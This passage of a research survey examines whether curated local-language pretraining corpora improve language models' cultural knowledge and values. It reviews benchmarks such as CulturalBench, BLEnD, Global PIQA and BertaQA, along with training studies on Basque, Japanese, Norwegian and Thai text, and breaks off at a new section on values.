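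The summaries are much less informative about the balance between languages. Developers describe the languages in general terms and don't have to give an amount for each, so a reader could learn that a model was trained on some Yoruba text but not how much. Developers report the total amount of text in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. ROOTS and Common Corpus would both fall into that band, although Common Corpus is about six times the size of ROOTS.

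### Do records help with cultural coverage?

Documentation can only help by showing people what is missing or where a model's answer may have come from, since it doesn't add any text. Search tools make both easier. The ROOTS search tool lets anyone look for an exact phrase or for passages with similar words, and shows extracts of up to 128 words with the name of the source dataset. Users can also flag a passage that invades their privacy or infringes their rights, although nobody has had a duty to act on the flags since BigScience ended.

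Piktus and colleagues used the tool to investigate the known tendency of language models to associate Muslims with violence. When they gave BLOOM the opening "Two Muslims walked into", 4 of 10 continuations mentioned guns or death. They then searched the corpus for "Two Muslims". Many of the passages from OSCAR mentioned violence or terrorism, while those from Wikipedia, scientific papers and websites chosen by volunteers were more varied. Ten continuations are too few to measure a bias, and the search doesn't prove that OSCAR caused it. But builders need this kind of evidence to decide how much weight to give a crawl such as OSCAR, and they couldn't get it if the documents had lost their source labels.

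Finding a text in a corpus doesn't mean the model learned it. BLOOM could complete Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which Piktus and colleagues found in at least 47 places, but not a less famous passage from *Macbeth* that appeared in at least 7. But if a search for a festival under all its usual names and spellings finds nothing, the model almost certainly did not learn about it from that corpus.

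OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds long stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. It keeps the more distinctive ones and within seconds displays the documents that contain them. It searches trillions of tokens of pretraining and post-training data.

Word-for-word matching can miss or misidentify the source of cultural knowledge. If a model learned about a naming ceremony from Yoruba pages and describes it in English, the tool may find no match, or it may find one in an English travel blog, which could mislead the reader about where the knowledge came from. The tool also requires the developer to make the training data searchable, which the makers of the leading commercial models don't do.

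A larger obstacle to studying coverage is that the records seldom include the place or culture a text describes. Language is a poor substitute, since some twenty countries use Spanish, for example. The publisher's location can also mislead, since a library in Madrid may hold a Peruvian novel. Even the BigScience Catalogue, which had an unusually detailed location field, recorded where the writers lived and not what they wrote about, so a Kenyan newspaper's report on the English football league would count as Kenyan.

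Builders could estimate where documents come from automatically, by counting the place names in each one. This would reveal an imbalance such as a Spanish corpus with a hundred mentions of Madrid for every one of Tegucigalpa, the capital of Honduras. It would miss most writing about everyday life, because people who write for local readers rarely name the country they live in.

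## How is cultural coverage in a model's outputs measured?

Measuring cultural coverage requires testing the model itself, because searching a corpus can show whether a festival appears in it, but not whether a model learned about the festival or would ever mention it. Researchers test three things that people often confuse: whether the model can answer factual questions about a culture, whether it adapts its answer when the prompt specifies a culture, and what it produces by default when the prompt doesn't. For example, someone in Lagos who asks for wedding advice without mentioning Nigeria gets the default answer, even if the model can answer detailed questions about Yoruba weddings.

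### Knowledge

For *CulturalBench* (2024), Chiu, Jiang and colleagues asked people to write questions from daily life in their own culture and to revise them until they were hard for an AI model. Five more people from the same place then answered each question, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed on an answer. This left 1,696 multiple-choice questions about 45 countries and regions. One question is about what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). OpenAI's o1, the best of 29 models, got 89.6% right, close to the human score of 92.4%.

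In a harder version, the model judges each of the four options true or false and must get all four right. o1 scored only 61.4% on this version. Chiu and colleagues suspect that models guess on the multiple-choice version, and they found that a program could score 40.4% on it without reading the question, by picking the option most closely associated with the country's name. But much of o1's drop may come from the requirement to get all four judgements right. A model that gets 88.5% of the separate judgements right, with independent errors, would get all four right 0.885⁴ ≈ 61% of the time.

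There are 142 questions with several right answers. For example, most Chinese people use chopsticks, but they also use spoons. On the harder version, models averaged 20.9% on these questions and 49.6% on the rest, so they tend to get the stereotypical answer right but miss other correct answers. These scores are from models of 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests models on everyday facts that few people write down. Native speakers from 16 countries and regions helped write 500 questions that make sense anywhere, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. Five people from each place answered them. This produced 15,000 short-answer questions in English and 12 other languages, and 37,557 multiple-choice questions in English. On short-answer questions in the local language, the 16 models tested in 2024 averaged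 79% for the United States and 12% for Ethiopia.

The Ethiopian score depends on both how well the model reads Amharic and what it knows about Ethiopia. For cultures whose languages have little text, models did better when asked in English. A new Amharic corpus could therefore raise the score by improving the model's Amharic, without teaching it anything about Ethiopian life.

*Global PIQA* (2025) makes it easier to tell these problems apart. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed to it, and they were offered co-authorship rather than pay. One half has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties, nearly all written by speakers without help from a language model. About 60% of these questions involve things like local foods or customs. One group read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check they sounded natural. The other half has 103 questions with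 as little cultural content as possible, translated into 131 varieties.

The format comes from PIQA, an English test of practical common sense. One PIQA question is how to separate an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle. The right answer is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go, and the wrong one is to keep pushing.

The closed systems tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best of them averaged over 90% on both the translated questions and the ones speakers wrote. Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model tested, scored 84.9% on the questions speakers wrote. Scores are much lower in some languages. The table shows the best score by any model, followed in brackets by that score corrected for guessing, (score − chance) / (1 − chance). The correction matters because the translated questions have four options and the others have only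 two.

| Language | Translated general questions | Questions written by speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% (93%) | 76% (52%) |
| Lingala | 92% (89%) | 72% (44%) |
| Idoma | 37% (16%) | 75% (50%) |
| Ekpeye | 33% (11%) | 65% (30%) |

In Lingala, the best models handle the language well but miss a lot of everyday knowledge, which local text might supply. In Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria, they barely follow the translated questions. The comparison is rough because speakers of different languages wrote questions of different difficulty, and because a score of 72% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about nine points.

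Exams are an easier source of questions. *INCLUDE* (2024) collects 197,243 questions from 1,926 exams in 44 languages and 52 countries. The questions come with official answers, but they cover what examiners think people should know, which leaves out most of the topics in BLEnD.

### Adaptation

For *NormAd*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) took etiquette rules for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website based on interviews with members of each community. They used GPT-4 to turn the rules into 2,633 short stories that don't name a country. In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's house to show how much he enjoyed the meal, and the model being tested has to judge whether this was acceptable. In Egypt, according to the Atlas, a guest should leave a little food.

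The model gets either the name of the country, the country with a general value such as respect for the host's effort, or the rule itself. The best models of 2024 scored under 82% when given the rule, compared with over 95% for people, and under 60% when given the country and value, compared with over 90% for people. The human scores come from a handful of graduate students. A model given the rule only needs to reason from it, so local text would help mainly when the prompt gives just the country.

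### Values

Tests of values have no right answers, so researchers compare a model's answers with those of survey respondents. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 survey questions, with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. One question is whether employers should favour people of their own country over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

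When the question named no country, the tested Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Asking how a Russian would answer brought its answers closer to those of Russians, which asking in Russian did not, but the model sometimes exaggerated Russian views. For example, it chose "morally unacceptable" for sex between unmarried adults 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how a Russian would answer, compared with about 31% of Russians.

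The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map uses ten questions from the World Values Survey, covering happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God in the respondent's life (rated from 1 to 10), homosexuality, abortion, national pride and two indices of priorities. Principal component analysis reduces each country's average answers to two coordinates. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (an emphasis on security) to self-expression. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) rebuilt the map and added OpenAI's GPT models, which landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

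Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated this with 12 models, including some as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten of them, including four from China, fell in the self-expression half. They could not place the other two because each refused some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused those on homosexuality and abortion.

### Comparing a model with two populations

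Agarwal and colleagues put a number on whether a model leans towards India or the United States. The calculation in Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues' *Fluent but Foreign* (2026) starts from the measure of similarity that Durmus and colleagues used. Let P(o) be the probability that the model gives to option o, Q(o) the share of a population that chose it, and M(o) the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(o) log₂[P(o)/M(o)] + ½ Σ Q(o) log₂[Q(o)/M(o)]

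Sim(P, Q) = 1 − √JSD(P, Q).

The square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no option, so similarity runs from 1 down to 0. The alignment differential for a question is

AD = Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, USA).

A positive value means that the model is closer to India. Indians and Americans disagree more on some questions than on others, which leaves more room for a model to lean, so the normalised version divides by the gap between the two populations:

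nAD = AD / (1 − Sim(India, USA)).

Suppose a model has a similarity of 0.5 to India and 0.7 to the United States, and the two countries have a similarity of 0.6 to each other. The differential is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The gap between the countries is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the normalised value is −0.2 / 0.4 = −0.5, which means the model leans towards the United States by half the maximum possible amount.

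The result can't go beyond −1 or 1 because the Jensen–Shannon distance d obeys the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Going from the model to the United States by way of India gives

d(model, USA) ≤ d(model, India) + d(India, USA).

Since d = 1 − Sim, the differential equals d(model, USA) − d(model, India). It is therefore at most d(India, USA), and swapping the countries gives the lower limit, −d(India, USA). Dividing by d(India, USA) inflates tiny differences when the countries almost agree, so Agarwal and colleagues used only the 94 questions where the countries' similarity was 0.6 or less.

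A differential of 0 means that the model is equally far from both countries, even if it is far from both. Similarity also depends on how confident a model is. If 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no, a model that always says yes has a similarity of 0.51, while one that picks at random scores 0.91. Durmus and colleagues note that models trained on human feedback tend to spread their probability less evenly over the options than pretrained models do. Post-training could therefore lower a model's similarity to every country without changing which answer it favours. The differential removes part of this effect, because overconfidence lowers both similarities.

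### Countries, small samples and disputed answers

All these tests except Global PIQA treat countries, or large regions, as cultures. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption for India with a test called Indica. They put 611 everyday questions to five people in each of five regions and accepted an answer for a region if at least four of its five people agreed. At least one region had an agreed answer on 515 questions, but all five regions had one on only 132. The five regions gave the same answer to 52 of those 132 questions (39.4%). The abstract gives this percentage as a share of all 515 questions, and people often quote it that way.

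The most common gift for new parents, for example, is jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, clothes in the east and west, and jewellery and sweets in central India. A test with one "Indian" answer would mark answers from most of the country wrong. But regional agreement is probably higher than measured, because strict matching counted "bangles" and "jewellery" as different answers, as it did "silk" and "silk and cotton" in a question about festive fabrics.

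Five people is also a very small sample. If 70% of a region would give the same answer, the chance that at least four of five respondents give it is only 53%, so many widely shared customs would not qualify. The respondents came from Prolific, an online survey platform, which makes them more likely to speak English and live in cities. BLEnD has the same weakness, and on average only 3.16 of its five respondents gave the most popular answer.

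When respondents disagree, benchmark builders can drop the question, as in CulturalBench, or accept any answer a respondent gave, as in BLEnD's short-answer questions. Dropping disputed questions leaves only the customs that everyone agrees on, so a model can get a perfect score without knowing about the disagreements within a culture, which anthropologists care about most. Accepting every answer makes a question easier the more respondents disagree.

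The number of questions per country can also be very small. Agarwal and colleagues used 46 CulturalBench questions about India and 20 about the United States. They asked each one 120 times, which averages out randomness in the model's answers but doesn't add questions. A score of 80% on 46 questions still has a margin of error of about 12 points.

### Wording and format

Value scores seem less stable than knowledge scores. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Khan and colleagues also found that a model's closeness to a culture on some values did not reliably predict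 its closeness on others.

On the cultural map, Nguyen and Ahmad moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries, just by making the instructions friendlier or more combative. They measured the problem for each model and question with

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture,

where σ_seed is the variation when the same prompt is repeated, σ_prompt is the variation across 30 wordings, and σ_culture is the spread between the 12 models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%.

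This is strong evidence against ranking models by their exact positions, but weaker evidence against the claim that they lean Western, because the ratio's denominator is the spread between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave almost the same Western answer, the ratio would be very high even though their answers clearly differed from India's. Nguyen and Ahmad found a Western lean in every model they could place.

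Multiple-choice tests are also unlike real use, since people who ask for a dinner idea don't supply four options. Free answers are closer to real use but harder to mark. When the prompt named a region, GPT-5.2 answered 18.6% of Indica's questions fully correctly and 67.6% partly correctly. The marking penalised extra information, so a partly correct answer doesn't necessarily show shallow knowledge. In a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only fault in 89 was extra information.

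Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) studied the scoring of longer answers in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*. Native speakers wrote 103 prompts in Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic and marked 302 answers against detailed criteria. Five language models marked the same answers. GPT-5.4 came closest to the human scores, differing by about 10 points on average, and the other four were too generous. The models did worst on criteria that depend on a native speaker's unstated sense of what is fitting, which is much of what a cultural test is meant to measure. Only one person marked each answer, though, so some of the difference may reflect that person's taste.

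### What a pretraining corpus could change

The tests differ most in what the prompt tells the model.

| Ability | What the prompt contains | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing | A factual or practical question about a culture | CulturalBench, BLEnD, Global PIQA, INCLUDE |
| Adapting | A situation or opinion question, with a country, value or rule | NormAd, GlobalOpinionQA with a country named |
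| Default | A question with no culture named | GlobalOpinionQA as written, the cultural map, part of Indica |

A pretraining corpus should affect knowledge most directly, because a model can't recall a custom missing from its training data. Adapting depends partly on the same knowledge and partly on following instructions, which models learn mostly in post-training. More Egyptian text might teach a model that guests leave some food, but it would not make the model better at applying a rule already in the prompt.

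Which culture a model defaults to depends on how common each culture is in the training text and on what post-training does. For 79 Indica questions, Madhusudan and colleagues offered different regions' answers as options without naming any region. With no bias, a model would pick each region's answer about 20% of the time. All eight models picked answers from central India (25–29%) and the north (22–26%) more often than that, and most picked those from the east and west less often. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Hindi, the main language of the north and centre, has far more web text than other Indian languages. If so, giving the other languages a larger sampling weight might make the regional shares more even, whereas adding a few million tokens at their natural share would hardly change them.

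Testing a model before post-training makes it easier to see what the corpus did. A freshly pretrained model may not answer questions properly, so *Global PIQA* includes a method that needs no instructions. For each candidate solution, the researcher computes

log P(solution | prompt) / length of the solution in bytes

and counts the model as right if the correct solution has the higher value. Dividing by length keeps the model from favouring a solution just because it is short. Two models trained on different corpora of the same size can be compared this way, in the local language and in English. A gain only in the local language could come from better reading, while a gain in both would suggest that the model had learned something about the culture.

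## Do curated local corpora teach models more about local culture?

A model can learn about a local custom from a curated corpus only if the corpus mentions the custom often enough and in enough different ways. Researchers can measure this frequency and variety for the few models whose developers publish all the training text.

### How often a fact must appear

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), about 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. The model's training text is Dolma, a mostly English corpus that anyone can search. For each fact, they counted the Dolma documents that mention both parts, such as "France" and "Paris".

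The chance of a right answer rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of documents (r = 0.93), so going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the document count that best separates the facts the model knew from those it didn't. It was 108 for English, 352 for Japanese and 3,485 for Arabic. These figures are rough guides rather than minimum requirements, since the model still answered 209 questions correctly in Arabic about facts below the cut-off. The Arabic figure is probably so high because the model knew so few facts in Arabic. When a model gets most questions wrong, the best cut-off is one that only the most common facts exceed.

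Many of the rare facts that the model got right came from English, where they were common, but this transfer mostly worked for facts about names.

If the English figure is roughly right, most small corpora can't teach models much. Most of FineWeb2's corpora have fewer than 10,000 documents. In a corpus of 10,000, a custom would have to appear in more than 1% of documents to reach 108 documents, which might be true of weddings but not of one village's festival.

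### Why varied contexts help

Training on the same page 20 times increases how often a model sees a fact without adding any new contexts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) compared repetition with variety using invented facts, such as that a metal named Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. They fine-tuned some small Qwen3 models on the same statement of each fact, repeated in two formats, and others on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

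Models that had seen only the repeated statement could often state the fact but not use it. When asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, such a model might state the melting rule but fail to conclude that the container would melt. The gap between stating a fact and using it was 26–28 percentage points after repetition and 3–4 points after varied examples. Further repetition did not consistently help.

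The researchers then taught the models twenty facts in a row. Models trained by repetition correctly answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. Learning one fact at a time is harder than pretraining, which mixes facts together. But *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes controlled pretraining studies with a similar result, in which models could answer questions about a fact only if they had seen it in several sentence patterns.

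Knowing a custom also involves knowing its exceptions. The Egyptian custom of leaving a little food on the plate, for example, may not apply at one's mother's table. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) studied simpler rules with exceptions, such as "airplanes are fast", which doesn't hold for airplanes with broken engines. They trained models with 68 million parameters on children's stories that included invented groups, such as fast things called pezzdens.

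A model trained only on the bare rule kept it in 90% of irrelevant contexts, but became more confident in only 3% of contexts that supported the rule. Training on examples with supporting contexts raised the 3% to 62% but lowered the 90% to 35%. A mixture of all kinds of example did best overall, but its 51% score was close to chance and only slightly above the 47% for repetition. In existing open models, Mun and colleagues found only weak links between the form of the training text and what the models learned, and most were not statistically significant.

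These results give a reason to prefer varied sources over more text of the same kind. An encyclopedia may state a rule of etiquette once, while novels, advice columns and forums show people following it, breaking it and arguing about it. None of these experiments used real customs, though, so applying the results to culture is a guess.

### From training text to dinner suggestions

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) gave OLMo-7B openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" for 110 cultures. They collected 300 continuations per culture about food and 300 about clothing, then searched Dolma for documents that could have taught the model each link between an item and a culture.

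To check whether a document is mainly about one culture, they used

d = log₂(mentions of the culture / mentions of all other cultures).

If a page mentions Malaysia six times and other countries three times, d = log₂ 2 = 1. A page with d of at least 0 counted as evidence if the item and the culture appeared within 2,048 tokens of each other, close enough for the model to process them together. A page with d between −1 and 0 counted only if the two were within two sentences of each other. An item was "memorised" for a culture if its share of such pages was much higher than the shares for other cultures. Biryani met this test for India, while roast turkey didn't meet it for any culture.

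The model tended to have memorised more foods and clothes for cultures mentioned in more documents, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. It had memorised an average of about 11 foods per culture but only 2 items of clothing, and no clothing for 65 of the 110 cultures. It sometimes filled the gaps with items from elsewhere, such as kimonos for South Koreans and, for Chileans, churrasco, which it had memorised as Brazilian.

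The model also seldom used what it had memorised. Memorised items made up 4% of the food answers and under 1% of the clothing answers on average, while generic items such as chicken, rice and jeans made up 79% and 91%. The generic answers aren't exactly wrong, since people in most countries wear jeans. Nearly all the generic clothes were at least 1,000 times as common in the training text as the memorised ones, so a few thousand extra documents might teach a model about a garment without making the model likely to mention it.

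Li and colleagues counted only documents that name the culture. People writing for local readers rarely name it, so the counts could understate what a local corpus teaches. A model could learn about a dish from Basque recipes and still not mention it when a user asks for Basque food.

### BertaQA

The clearest experiment on local text is *BERTAQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024), from the University of the Basque Country. Its quiz has 4,756 questions with three options each. About half concern Basque culture, such as the birthplace of Julian Retegi, a champion of the ball game pelota. The rest are of general interest, such as who wrote the music for the James Bond films. Both halves come from the same source and cover the same eight subjects, from literature to sport. Professional translators put the original Basque questions into English, leaving out those that require knowledge of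 the Basque language.

The researchers gave the quiz to Llama 2, a Meta model trained mostly on English, and to Latxa, which is Llama 2 after continued pretraining on 4.2 billion tokens of Basque. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after the Basque training. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

| Parameters | Quiz language | Questions on Basque culture | General questions |
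| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | English | 41.5 → 47.7 | 64.3 → 53.3 |
| 7 billion | Basque | 34.9 → 49.5 | 37.1 → 50.8 |
| 13 billion | English | 43.6 → 56.6 | 70.4 → 67.5 |
| 13 billion | Basque | 34.1 → 60.2 | 43.8 → 65.5 |
| 70 billion | English | 49.2 → 62.6 | 77.7 → 73.6 |
| 70 billion | Basque | 37.4 → 64.9 | 54.2 → 72.2 |

The gains in Basque may come partly from better comprehension of the language rather than more knowledge of the culture, since Llama 2 could barely understand Basque and scores on general questions rose too.

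The English scores are much stronger evidence, because Llama 2 already handled English well. The largest Latxa model gained 13.5 points on Basque culture and lost 4.1 on general questions. After correction for guessing, its score on Basque culture rose from 24% to 44%. With about 2,400 questions on Basque culture, chance could explain only a few points of that rise. The model must have learned facts from Basque text and used them in English. Etxaniz and colleagues call this the first solid evidence of knowledge passing from a language with little text to one with a lot. Most of the knowledge carried over to English, since the model scored only 2.2 points higher on these questions in Basque.

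The smallest model lost more general knowledge. In English, it gained 6.2 points on Basque culture but lost 11.1 on general questions. A researcher who tested only general knowledge would have concluded that the Basque text just made the model worse.

Latxa is good evidence for adding local text but provides little evidence about how to choose it, because nobody trained a second model on 4.2 billion tokens chosen by someone else or by a program. The team used all the public Basque corpora that met a minimum standard of quality. Most of the text was crawled, some of it by Common Crawl and some from particular good websites, and news was the largest part.

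General-purpose models also improved without this extra training. Llama 3 70B scored 59.6% on Basque culture in English, 10.4 points more than Llama 2 and only 3 points less than Latxa. GPT-4 Turbo scored 72.2%. Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo are both from 2024, and current models probably score higher.

### Does the result hold for other languages?

*Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (Saito, Mizuki and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 earlier reports on models for languages other than English. The results conflicted for skills such as mathematics and summarisation, but studies that tested local knowledge in Basque, Hindi and Japanese found gains.

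Saito and colleagues then ran 19 tests in Japanese and English on 35 models. They used only pretrained models, so that post-training would not affect the results. Principal component analysis reduced the 19 scores to a few underlying abilities. The first was general ability and explained 65% of the variation. The second explained 15% and consisted mainly of answering questions about Japan and translating from English into Japanese.

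For each model, they estimated how much computation had gone into each language:

budget for a language = parameters × training tokens in that language.

General ability rose with the English training budget (correlation 0.92). Japanese ability rose with the Japanese budget (0.78) and was almost unrelated to the English one (0.16). More English training made models better at school subjects, arithmetic and programming, even when the questions were in Japanese, but it hardly helped with questions about Japanese history, geography and society.

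The Japanese budget combines model size with the number of Japanese training tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion Japanese tokens has the same budget as an 80-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion. Size alone can't explain the result, because the English budget includes size too. The 35 models also differ in many other ways, such as how their developers cleaned the text, and Saito and colleagues didn't control any of these. The pattern held when they looked only at the 20 models trained from scratch.

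The two tests of knowledge about Japan draw on Japanese Wikipedia, so they show that Japanese text teaches models encyclopedic facts but reveal less about everyday habits. Together with BertaQA, though, they are fairly convincing evidence that models learn local facts from text in the local language, and learn more of them from more text.

### Books and newspapers in Norway

A Norwegian project varied the type of source used for training. Publishers had asked for compensation if developers trained models on their books and newspapers, so the culture ministry asked the National Library to find out how much these texts improve models. The library had digitised almost every Norwegian book and about 85% of the country's newspapers.

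de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, compared two corpora. The base corpus had 40 billion words from the web, public documents, and older or openly licensed publications. The extended corpus had 82 billion. The additional text included about 27 billion words of books and newspapers under copyright, and most of the rest was foreign-language text and code, to keep the proportions the same. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on each corpus, once from scratch and once starting from Mistral 7B, a mostly English model. Every run had the same length, about 256 billion tokens, so a model trained on the base corpus read it about three times and one trained on the extended corpus read it about twice.

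The books and newspapers raised the total score across nine skills by 6.7% when training started from scratch, but made little difference to the world knowledge score.

| Training text | World knowledge, from scratch | World knowledge, starting from Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base corpus | 41.1 | 53.3 |
| Extended corpus | 43.4 | 51.5 |

Mistral scored 58.9 before any of this training, more than all four models.

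The researchers also trained the from-scratch base model further on nine selections of the copyrighted text. Its world-knowledge score hardly changed, ranging from 39.7 with fiction to 41.9 with non-fiction and newspapers. Books first written in Norwegian did about as well as translated ones (41.6 and 41.0). Other skills changed much more. Newspapers raised the score for Norwegian grammar and idiom from 38.3 to 58.2, and fiction made the model's writing more varied.

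Despite this seemingly discouraging result, library collections may still teach a model about local culture. The world-knowledge score combines questions about Norway with general ones, including school science, so it could hide a local gain. For example, the smallest Latxa model, which is the same size as the Norwegian models, improved by 6.2 points on Basque culture in English, but its average over local and general questions fell by about 2.5 points. Separate scores for the questions about Norway would show whether the Norwegian models made a similar gain.

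The books and newspapers also helped less overall when training started from Mistral rather than from scratch. Better sources likewise helped the already pretrained model less in the Danish Dynaword experiment. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that the amount of training may matter more than the quality of the text, or that Mistral's developers may already have used similar material.

### Mangosteen

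People often cite Mangosteen, a Thai corpus of 47.4 billion tokens, as evidence that local curation improves cultural knowledge. Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) built it by starting with Dolma's cleaning software and rewriting the rules that did not suit Thai. They dropped the rule that lines must end in punctuation, because Thai sentences usually don't. They added filters for Thai pornography and for gambling sites, which are illegal in Thailand but common in FineWeb2's Thai text. They also removed news pages that break off at the Thai equivalent of "read more".

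The non-web sources include Wikipedia, laws, government documents, company reports, books and YouTube subtitles. They add only 1.5 billion tokens, or 3% of the corpus. Of these documents, 41% are encyclopedic texts and 31% are legal or government texts. Subtitles and educational material (which includes classical literature) seem the most likely to describe how Thai people live, but they make up less than 6% of the documents.

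To test the cleaning, the team trained a series of 124-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each. The full cleaning cut the crawl from 202 million documents to 25 million and raised the average score on a set of Southeast Asian tests from 7.0 to 17.8. Re-cleaning FineWeb2's Thai text raised its score from 11.3 to 15.7 but made no real difference on a second set of tests. Because every model trained on the same number of tokens, these results support the idea that people who know a language can improve on automatic cleaning. But the models were too small to test for cultural knowledge, and the team never removed the non-web sources to measure their effect.

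The cultural result comes from a larger model, which the team made by continuing the pretraining of SEA-LION, an 8-billion-parameter Southeast Asian model, on all of Mangosteen. The new model averaged 43.4 on the Southeast Asian tests, compared with 39.3 for SEA-LION and 41.5 for Typhoon 2, another Thai model. It also scored higher than the other models in the cultural category of a chat test, though the team shows this only in a chart without figures. It did worse on science and technology, much as Latxa did on general questions.

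Ai2's *How researchers adapted Dolma for better Thai language models* (2026) reports that the team sees the cultural result as evidence that locally relevant data helps models represent the communities they serve. The experiment can't show whether this is true. The new model had trained on tens of billions more Thai tokens than SEA-LION, so ordinary Thai web text might have produced the same gain. The team also seems to have started from the instruction-tuned version of SEA-LION but compared the result with the version before instruction tuning, which could affect a chat test. The team had the resources for only one full training run.

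### BLOOM and Apertus

BLOOM should be a better test of community curation, because volunteers chose many of its sources and Basque was one of the languages they worked on. Etxaniz and colleagues tested BLOOM on BertaQA but left it out of their main results because it scored close to chance.

This is weak evidence against community curation. Basque made up about 0.14% of BLOOM's training text, and BLOOM dates from 2022. XGLM, a multilingual model that Meta trained on crawled text at about the same time, also scored close to chance. Neither model was good enough for differences in the Basque training text to show up in the scores.

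To test Apertus, a much newer family of open Swiss models, its developers wrote SwitzerlandQA, a set of questions in German, French, Italian, Romansh and English about the whole country, individual cantons and individual communes. According to *Apertus* (2025), they took questions from naturalisation exams where they could and asked the cantons' culture departments for more material. As a result, some cantons are covered better than others.

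*Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model with Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese model of similar size. Apertus trails by 13 points on English knowledge tests but by only two or three on a group of multilingual and cultural tests. The smaller gap is consistent with a benefit from the Apertus team's attention to many languages, but the models differ in training text, length of training and post-training, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. The group also includes multilingual science questions, so it doesn't measure cultural knowledge alone.

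### Amount, source or community?

The studies varied different things, and few of them varied only one.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Who chose or cleaned the text | Effect on local knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Etxaniz and colleagues | Amount of Basque text | Starting model and quiz | Researchers in the Basque Country, mostly from crawls | Up 13.5 points in English for the largest model |
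| Saito and colleagues | Amount of Japanese text and model size | Tests | Many different developers | Correlation of 0.78 with the Japanese budget |
| Li and colleagues | Number of documents about each culture | Model and prompts | Ai2, mostly from crawls | More documents, more memorised foods and clothes |
| de la Rosa and colleagues | Type of source | Model size and length of training | Researchers, with library and publishers' collections | Up 2.3 points from scratch, down 1.8 from Mistral, on a mixed test |
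| Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues, small models | Cleaning rules | Model size and number of tokens | Thai researchers | Not tested |
| Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues, large model | Amount of Thai text, sources and cleaning | Model size and final instruction tuning | Thai researchers | Higher in one category, without figures |

None of these studies compares text that a community chose with an equal amount of crawled text in the same language and then tests local knowledge. The small Thai models offer the closest comparison for data cleaning, but nobody tested them on knowledge of Thailand. The Dynaword experiment included no crawled corpus and no test of knowledge.

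The missing experiment would need little computing. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 47 billion tokens in a day and a half with 64 GPUs, so a billion tokens would take under an hour on the same machines. A team could take two copies of one model and continue pretraining one on a billion tokens of crawled Swahili and the other on a billion tokens from sources that Swahili speakers had picked. A third copy, trained on sources picked by careful people who didn't know Swahili, would show whether any improvement came from local knowledge or just from careful selection.

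The team would find it harder to collect a billion tokens that speakers had picked and to write a quiz like BertaQA in Swahili and English. The quiz would also have to be long. If both models score around 50%, a 3-point gap is enough to rule out chance with 2,400 questions, but the gap would have to be about 20 points with 46 questions.

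## Do they change the values and norms that models express?

BertaQA tests factual knowledge, so it can't show whether Latxa's answers to questions about religion, family or politics also became more like those of Basques. A model could learn who the pelota champions are without coming to share the opinions of the people who watch them.

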